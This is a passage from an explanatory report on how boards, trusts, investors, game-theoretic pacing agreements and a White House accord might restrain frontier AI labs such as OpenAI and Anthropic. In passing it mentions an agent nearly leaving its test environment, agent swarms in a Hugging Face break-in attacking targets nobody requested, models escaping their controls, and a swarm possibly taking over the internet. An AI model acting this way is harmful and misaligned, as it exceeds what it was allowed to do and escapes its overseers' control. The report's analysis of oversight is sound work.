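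An AI version of aviation's incident reporting system could let staff report near misses, such as an agent that almost left its test environment, to a public body with no power to fine anyone. The UK AI Security Institute comes closer to that description than its American counterpart, which belongs to a department that can force models off the market. But AI researchers hold no licence that a regulator could promise not to suspend, so the immunity would have to protect them from their employers. They would also be easier to identify than pilots, because a report about an unreleased model might point to a team of ten people even with every name removed. To reduce that risk, the public body could limit publication to problems that had appeared at several labs, but it would then need another way to pass on urgent warnings.

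## Can boards and investors hold a company back?

A company's board of directors, unlike a public body that only collects reports, can order managers to fix a danger and replace a chief executive who ignores it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each also given power over the board to a separate body meant to put the public ahead of profit. Neither company has announced that this body has stopped a model.

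### What directors can do, and why they rarely do it

A board hires and dismisses the chief executive and sets executives' pay. It can also insist on approving important releases and ask a committee of directors to oversee safety. An executive who earns a bonus for launching a model by June will argue for that date. Requiring executives to satisfy a safety committee before a launch makes them leave time for its questions.

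Safety bonuses can reward the wrong thing. Transocean paid its executives safety bonuses for 2010, the year of the Deepwater Horizon disaster. It told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety by its usual injury measures.

Directors typically meet several times a year and learn most of what they know from the managers they supervise. They also face little legal risk in approving a release, because under the business judgment rule, American courts rarely second-guess directors who informed themselves and had nothing personal to gain. Boards can dismiss the chief executive, but that is too drastic a response to every doubt about a test result.

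### Sam Altman's dismissal and return

In 2023 OpenAI was a charity that controlled a business, and its directors had no duty to maximise investors' returns. On 17 November they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

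An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to Altman's dismissal. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how a board would handle a dangerous model. But it showed that directors with the legal power to remove a chief executive may still have to reverse the decision if staff and investors can move the business to another company. Boards may also know little about what their company is doing. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

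### What OpenAI's foundation can do now

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its original plan would have ended the charity's control of the business, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, objected and negotiated conditions.

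The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business. It also holds special shares that let it alone appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can order precautions "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model passes the company's own safety thresholds, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that followed the restructuring closely, called this "a critical foundational requirement".

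The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI makes these powers harder to remove quietly. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and the foundation must give the state at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, or the loss of its right to appoint directors. This gives the state time to go to court, though not a veto. The attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review such changes, and senior company staff must be available to meet the office every quarter.

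The foundation is less independent of the company than its powers suggest. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said of them that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI's share value. To limit the overlap, the conditions required two foundation directors to stay off the company's board. One is the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board in September 2026, a month before the deadline for having a second such director.

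The memorandum promised the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions. But under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee probably has to step in to change the outcome. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but he would not say whether it had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control "is illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The committee might have privately prevented a bad release, but outsiders cannot tell.

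### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation for longer. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust's special Class T share now lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The trustees choose their own successors.

Anthropic phased in the Trust's power to choose directors. According to Anthropic, Trust-chosen directors first became a majority of the board in April 2026, when the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. They were still a minority in February, when the company dropped its promise to pause. The policy then in force let the board approve changes after consulting the Trust, so the trustees could advise against the change but not veto it.

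The majority did not last long. By October one of the Trust's four seats was empty, so it had chosen only three of the six remaining directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis on LessWrong (loops, 2026), reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie. Trustees who want to restrain management therefore have to keep the Trust's board seats filled.

The trustees also have to recognise a dangerous model. The chair, Neil Shah, comes from global health, and the other trustees in October were Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the Trust looked like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Experienced outsiders may be better at standing up to a chief executive than at judging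 whether a model can escape its controls, so they would need technical advice from someone other than management.

Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the trust agreement. The Trust's terms were still undisclosed days before the company filed its prospectus, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article.

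### What the public offering changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The listing gave its seven founders more control than before, whereas a typical listing makes a company answer to new owners. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single new founders' share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares the company sells. Until then the founders had no extra votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

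The founders' share determines who fills the three seats that the Trust does not control. Before the offering, holders of preferred stock, mainly outside investors, elected one of those three directors.

The Trust kept its four seats, but one now comes with a restriction. If the Trust names a new "designated" director, or removes the current one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and send the decision to a vote of employees (ifeng's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), citing TechCrunch). So without the employees' support, the Trust can be sure of only three seats, the same number as the founders. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such committees, but exempts companies that one holder controls (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report).

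Anthropic's employees might defend the Trust, since some joined for the company's stated mission. But they own shares that could lose value if a model is late, and at OpenAI in 2023 nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

The balance of power will shift again when most of the founders have left and their special share disappears. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company from then on.

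### If managers wanted to release a dangerous model

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could order a halt directly, but it would first have to learn of the danger, perhaps from Transluce's confidential findings. If managers refused to halt, the foundation could replace the company's directors, and the new directors could dismiss Altman.

Anthropic's trustees would take longer to stop a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes, citing the prospectus, that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They could advise the directors to stop the release, then replace any who refused. The new board could then overrule Amodei or dismiss him. If this took three weeks and the release was a week away, the model would be on sale before the board could stop it.

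| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the directors? | The foundation chooses all of them | The Trust chooses four of seven; the founders' share decides the rest |
| Who normally decides on a release? | The chief executive or someone he designates | Management; the prospectus has no clear rule for referring a release to the board |
| Who can order a halt? | The Safety and Security Committee or the company's board | The board |
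| What can the outside body do if managers resist? | Replace any director | Replace its own directors, subject to an employee vote in one case |
| Has it publicly stopped a model? | No | No |

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. In October, its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust appointed both, so the committee is the trustees' most natural source of information.

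### The duty to pay attention

Shareholders can sue directors who neglect a company's most important risks. The rule comes from a 1996 Delaware case about Caremark, a health care company whose staff had allegedly paid doctors for referrals. Directors break this rule if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. The plaintiff has to show bad faith, not just carelessness.

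Shareholder suits accusing directors of failing to oversee their company almost always failed until 2019, when Delaware's Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss the subject, although food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

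Two years later a judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing, the maker of the 737 MAX. (The section on outside testers describes the plane's certification.) The complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that directors did not regularly discuss it. It also alleged that after the first crash they accepted management's assurances and treated the accident largely as a publicity and legal problem. The judge ruled that if these facts were true, the directors had failed in both ways, by having no proper reporting system and by ignoring a glaring warning.

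The case settled before trial for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. The directors themselves paid nothing. The settlement was about 1% of the more than $20 billion that the crashes cost the company. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with aviation safety experience, and it had already created a safety committee in 2019. The committee could ask for safety reports but could not inspect every aircraft, and in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts.

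A lab's board could meet the basic duty fairly easily with a committee, regular reports, and minutes showing that directors discussed them. But each report makes it harder for directors to plead ignorance later. A director who took no action on repeated warnings in the quarterly briefings that SB 53 requires would be in a weaker position than one who never received any.

Delaware law is stricter about deliberate lawbreaking. In 2011 a judge considering a suit over the Massey Energy mine explosion, which killed 29 people, wrote that Delaware "does not charter law breakers". Directors may not approve a violation even if it would be profitable. This changes the earlier comparison between the cost of a delay and the cost of a fine, because directors who knowingly chose the fine could be sued. But the rule applies only if the release is illegal. Courts usually treat a legal but reckless risk as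 a business decision, so directors' duties depend heavily on what legislators have already prohibited.

Public benefit status mostly permits directors to be cautious. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that Twitter's directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's high offer even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could consider the public as well as the price. But they decide how to balance the two, and a court will normally accept any informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest. Only shareholders can sue over that decision, which rules out people harmed by a model who own no shares. In a listed company, the shareholders suing need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, and $2 million is about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's offer price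 of $83. OpenAI has a stricter rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues, and two attorneys general are monitoring it.

### Which way do investors push?

Investors have sometimes pressed a whole industry to become safer. After a mine-waste dam in Brazil collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people, a group of investors led by the Church of England's pension board asked more than 700 mining companies to disclose the state of their own waste dams. Mining companies, investors and the United Nations agreed on a global safety standard the following year. Investors pressed competing companies at the same time, but only after a disaster.

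Whether an investor gains from caution depends on what else they own. Suppose delaying a model would cut the value of a $1.5 trillion lab by 2%, or $30 billion, and a disaster would destroy a fifth of the $150 trillion value of the world's listed companies. A fund that owns a share of every company gains if the delay lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. Someone whose whole fortune is in the lab, and who would lose all of it in the disaster, gains only if the delay lowers the chance by more than 2 percentage points, twenty times as much. The fund has less reason to favor delay if a rival would cause the same disaster anyway.

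At Anthropic, people whose wealth is concentrated in the company hold a voting majority, so a shareholder proposal would fail even if every outside investor supported it. The founders of Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta also hold voting majorities. Shareholder proposals are usually only advisory anyway. In December 2023, 21% of the votes at Microsoft backed a request for a report on AI and misinformation, and in 2024, 37.5% of the votes at Apple backed a request for more openness about AI. Neither proposal asked the company to slow down.

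The founders' majority protects Anthropic from impatient shareholders. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company also expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and an accompanying private sale. Anthropic therefore does not need to please the market to pay next year's bills. But the share price affects what founders and employees are worth. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reported before the offering, a 1% fall costs shareholders $15 billion, over twenty times the revenue Anthropic might lose from a month's delay. Some of its investors also gain from its spending. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers customers financing for it, bought about $1 billion of stock.

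Going public makes it riskier for a company to misstate safety. In 2022 Boeing paid the SEC $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the 737 MAX after the crashes. A lab can protect itself by warning investors frankly, and those who buy after the warning have less reason to complain if it later slows down. But Mowshowitz found that Anthropic played down both the danger from AI and its own willingness to bear real costs for safety in its prospectus. Anthropic also told investors there that it would lose to its rivals unless its AI could help build better AI, and that it would not slow down alone. Investors who believed this would have good reason to object if it did pause alone.

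### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself had called dangerous, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suited it. It concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signers included the AI pioneer Judea Pearl, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development. Some signers, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, run other AI companies. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) described the signers as a rare coalition.

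Much of the factual case is sound. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and its draft bill would have made emergency orders harder to issue. The verdict is more debatable, because Anthropic's C+ in the *AI Safety Index* was the highest grade any company received, though ranking first doesn't show that a company is careful enough.

Anthropic had answered similar criticism in September, after Coxon's resignation. It said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which no longer contained the commitment to pause.

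The statement did not stop the offering. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading, 7% above the offer price, after the Center for AI Safety had publicised the criticism. Nobody can say what the price would have been without the criticism. The signers had not asked investors for anything specific, such as votes for a new director or a condition on buying the shares. Even if they had, the founders could have outvoted the investors.

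## When does it pay rival labs to slow down together?

Anthropic told investors that it would not slow down alone, but it might if others did too. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would prefer a pause if every competitor joined in, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said much the same. But Amodei said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and examine why coordination is so hard.

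Each lab might gain by racing no matter what its rivals do. All of them would then race, even if they would all be better off going slower. Any lab that promised to slow down would have a reason to break the promise, so it would take a penalty to stop them. If labs instead gain by racing only when their rivals race, each would willingly slow down if it expected the others to do the same, so they would mainly need to know what their rivals are doing.

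Economists call a set of choices an equilibrium if nobody could do better by changing only their own. A situation can have more than one equilibrium, such as everyone driving on the left or everyone driving on the right.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh worked out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

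Each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (paused) to 1 (as fast as it can go) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so one unit is a year's progress at full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster strikes at a yearly rate λ, called the hazard, which may be constant or rise with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the firms pause above the threshold, the danger continues until the threshold catches up with their existing models.

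In this model, development costs nothing, and a firm with capability A earns profits of e^(αA − βB) when its rival has capability B. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. Under racing, both firms always develop at full speed. Under pacing, tied firms stay on the threshold and move at speed g. If one pulls ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait. Their main theorem divides the possibilities by the size of the hazard:

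- Below (1−g)(α−β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
- Between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1−g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

If the hazard rises with distance, the theorem uses the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

### A worked example

Suppose that safety advances at half the labs' full speed (g = 0.5), α is 0.5, β is 0.2, the discount rate is 0.4, and the hazard is constant. These numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. If both labs pace, their profits grow at a rate of 0.15 a year without risk. If both race, profits grow at 0.30, but the hazard offsets some of that growth. A stream of profits that grows forever is worth 1 divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate, so, in multiples of current yearly profit:

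Value of joint pacing = 1 / (0.4 − 0.15) = 4

Value of joint racing = 1 / (0.4 − 0.3 + λ)

The two are equal at λ = 0.15, or about a 14% chance of disaster within a year.

| Hazard a year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 4 | 5 | Racing |
| 0.15 | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 0.20 | 4 | 3.3 | Either |
| 0.30 | 4 | 2.5 | Pacing |

The two values cover only what the labs earn when they act alike. The theorem establishes whether either lab would keep to the slower speed. Pacing becomes an equilibrium at the same hazard, 0.15, because a lab that breaks away gains no lead. Its rival notices immediately and starts racing too. Below 0.15, pacing is not an equilibrium, because a lab that breaks away is sure of at least the value of joint racing. If its rival stays slow, the risk is the same as in joint racing, since only the leader's capability counts,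 and the faster lab earns higher profits.

At a hazard of 0.20, both labs would prefer to pace, but they can still get stuck in a race. If a lab slows to the threshold while its rival keeps racing, the slower lab's profits grow at only 0.05 a year. Even if its lead were so large that the rival never caught up, its future would be worth 2.9, less than the 3.3 it gets by racing. The value of racing falls to 2.9 at a hazard of (1−g)α, or 0.25. Above that hazard, a leading lab gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

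Real growth rates could raise the cutoffs a lot. Anthropic's recent growth of 47% a quarter equals a rate of about 1.5 a year. If α−β were that large and g were 0.5, pacing would be worthwhile only at a hazard above 0.77, which means a better than even chance of disaster within a year. This surely overstates the cutoff, because such growth can't last and some of it would continue even if the lab slowed down. Still, a lab growing this quickly gives up a lot by slowing down, even if its rivals do too.

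### What makes pacing easier

Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety progress favours pacing, because labs sacrifice less growth by waiting for it. A higher hazard also favours pacing, as does patience if the hazard rises with distance, because the worst risks then come later in the race.

However fast safety research goes, it may not end the race on its own. Suppose the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. As g approaches 1, racing labs pull away from the threshold more slowly, so racing becomes safer. But racing also yields less extra growth, and neither effect fully outweighs the other. With the numbers in the example, racing remains an equilibrium at any g below 1 if each year's worth of full-speed progress above the threshold adds 0.05 or less to the hazard. Pacing may also be an equilibrium, but the labs would still have to move to it from racing.

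Whether labs will pause also depends on how far ahead of safety they already are. At a constant hazard of 0.20 in the example, two tied labs will pause if they are less than about 3.4 months of full-speed progress above the threshold. The longest such pause lasts nearly seven months, during which their profits stand still and the danger continues. If they are more than about 3.4 months above the threshold, they would lose more by waiting than they would gain, so they keep racing. An agreement may therefore stop being worthwhile to the labs if they put it off.

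### When a rival's models are hidden

In the analysis so far, each lab sees immediately when the other speeds up. But in practice, labs develop and use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A lab that secretly switches from pacing to racing builds a lead before its rival can respond, and the rival never closes the gap. With a six-month lag and g at 0.5, this lead equals three months of full-speed work.

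In the example, the longest lag that pacing can survive depends heavily on the hazard. It is about five months at a hazard of 0.16 and about two and a half years at 0.20. At 0.25 and above, pacing can survive any lag, because racing is too dangerous to be worth the lead. Below 0.15, pacing can't survive even a short lag. Racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, though Fudenberg and Koh use a looser definition of equilibrium for this result.

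They suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag by tracking progress inside the labs. A rival would need to know roughly how capable the hidden models are, but not how they work. METR's published estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models comes close to this. Transluce's work at OpenAI would help much less, because its findings on internal-only models stay confidential.

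This version of the model assumes that hidden capability is harmless until a lab deploys it. The Hugging Face break-in, which involved models under evaluation, shows that this is not always true. If internal models can cause a disaster, a lab that races in secret takes on the danger before it earns anything from the new models. That makes cheating somewhat less attractive, but the secret race also exposes the rival to a risk it doesn't know about.

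Faster news of a rival's stop can even make stopping harder. In their July paper, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent and that each lab suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. In one illustration, a lab believes there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, but the hazard is so high that stopping can still be worthwhile. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, both labs can stop together at the start. With faster news, each does better to race until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. Stopping becomes possible again when the average delay falls below about seven months, because a lab that stops first can then expect a willing rival to follow soon. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm if labs trust each other very little.

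### How people behaved in a race

These models assume that firms calculate perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the study behind the racing game mentioned earlier, tested how people behave. The study recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a safe choice moved a company forward one step and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The company in front at the end won a prize worth £2, or the two split it if they tied.

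Only a winner could lose everything it had earned, including the prize, because of unsafe choices. The chance of this setback was the share of its choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task also did not predict how they raced.

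The rival's last move mattered more. If the rival had just chosen unsafe, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.3 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

The evidence that falling behind pushed players toward the unsafe option is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, enough to turn an even chance into 57%. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers excluded players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe themselves, the estimate was that falling behind made another unsafe choice less likely. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

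Players responded strongly to a rival's last move, which fits the idea that labs will match what they see each other do. But the game gave players little reason to slow down together. Two players who both chose unsafe earned twice as much in a round as two who both chose safe, and no disaster could hurt them both.

### Where real labs differ from the model

More than two companies train frontier models, which probably makes pacing harder. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

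The number of labs may matter less if each can see what the others are doing. In their July paper, Fudenberg and Koh put an upper limit on how far two firms will go when each sees immediately that the other has stopped, and they note that the argument extends to larger groups. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the racing game in groups of up to five and found no steady rise in unsafe choices as groups grew. Their results are weak evidence about companies, because some of the models recalled the rules well but lost track of the state of the race.

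Real labs, unlike the two firms in the model, don't know exactly where the safety threshold is, and they may disagree about it. A lab that believes the threshold is still far off will see no danger in continuing, and its rival will struggle to tell honest disagreement from cheating. This makes pacing harder, although a cautious lab might allow for its uncertainty by staying further below the threshold. The labs may also be able to change g, the rate at which the threshold rises. If they move staff and computing from capability to safety research when they slow down, g rises and they give up less by pacing. But if safety researchers need newer models to study, slowing down could reduce g.

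The assumption that a disaster ends every firm's profits also appears in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's well-known 2016 model of an AI race, according to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). But many actual disasters would leave the labs in business and mostly harm other people. If each disaster destroyed only half of the labs' future profits, and more disasters could follow, a hazard of 0.20 would affect their choices only as much as a hazard of 0.10 does when a disaster ends all profits. Pacing would then no longer be an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh point out that labs would find it easier to pace if they cared about harm to others.

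A large enough prize for the winner could keep labs from slowing down together, even if a disaster would hit everyone. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a lead raises a lab's profits gradually and never shuts its rival out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. It concludes that racing is then the only rational strategy, although well-designed liability could still deter a lab from deploying an unsafe model.

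New entrants would also make an agreement harder to keep. A company that is far behind adds no danger in the model, because only the leader's capability counts, but it takes profits from the labs that are waiting. Once it reaches the frontier, it may refuse to slow down, leaving the others to race or fall behind. The cost of computing limits the number of possible entrants, but one may be enough, whether it is a new American company or a Chinese developer. In Fudenberg and Koh's July paper, if labs think it likely enough that a rival will never stop, every equilibrium is a race, even between two labs that would both have been willing to stop.

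## What have the labs agreed to, and what enforces it?

Before labs can slow down together, each needs to know that the others are willing. Within a nine-hour period on 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX and a co-founder of Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace. Seventeen days later, their companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, along with Meta and Nvidia. The accord covers monitoring and audits but sets no limit on speed.

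### Four statements in one day

Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke first, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because labs were using it to build the next generation of AI, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

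Amodei used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, while training continued. He proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, which he thought would need government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

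Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now runs the lab formerly called xAI, answered an hour later that "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Sam Altman agreed that labs needed to pace frontier development and promised OpenAI would match the offer to evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). He also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said "the details need working through".

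Only Amodei and Altman made specific promises that day about how they would develop AI, and both promised access for evaluators. Anthropic delivered most of it in October, while OpenAI's version turned out narrower. Nobody named a training run they would delay. METR's October study suggested that Anthropic had sped up. OpenAI paused some training that summer, but only after its own accidents and without any agreement with its rivals.

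David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their statements were a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing was dangerous but pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race. Anthropic would keep its lead if everyone slowed down. Amodei may still be right about the danger, but his company's interest in the outcome is a reason to have someone else decide how fast the labs may go.

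In March 2023, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and many others signed an open letter calling on labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major lab paused, and Musk, who had also signed, announced his own AI company that July. Amodei now argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

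In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them. But he still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable.

### The White House accord

The accord began with a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for the Chinese president. Zuckerberg wrote the draft, according to reports that Stan (2026) summarises in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most labs train on, helped gather support. President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. (Trump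 had just ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

The signers were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out what each company agreed to do:

- monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and make sure they do not break into other systems;
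- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it as well;
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text, but their companies did not sign. Both companies develop their own models and sell computing to the labs. No Chinese or European developer signed.

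The signers also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" into law, as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, but for now it creates no legal duty.

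### The deadlines for January 2027

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The first two columns of this table are based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The third lists possible ways for outsiders to tell whether a commitment has changed anything.

| Deadline | Commitment | Evidence that it binds |
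| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team can delay a launch and does not answer to the managers of the product |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The company names the auditor and lets it publish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap has dates and measures that the company could visibly miss |
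| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The company publishes them, and they are about as strict as its rivals' |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | The committee says what it found, including any failures |

The last commitment is weaker than the others. The companies only "will aim" to hold the board meeting by the end of January, according to the White House's wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, meet every later deadline, and release several models before anyone reports whether its controls work.

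The accord requires less change from some signers than from others. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators and board safety committees, so they may be able to meet two of the deadlines by relabelling what they have.

According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the 120-day period that began when the task force adopted its charter ends around 12 February 2027. The task force has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on AI risk, including how companies control their models. By the end of the 120 days, outsiders should know whether all six companies met their dates. A missed date would be the most informative outcome. If officials named the company and it lost a contract, or they recommended compulsory audits, the others would have reason to take the next deadline seriously. Simply postponing the date would show them that it could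 be postponed again.

When the task force told labs in October to report incidents, it warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The Commerce Department's orders to Anthropic in June showed that officials can act if they want to. But the vice president has praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). A lab therefore has to guess whether breaking a promise would bring a severe penalty or none.

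### Two looser arrangements

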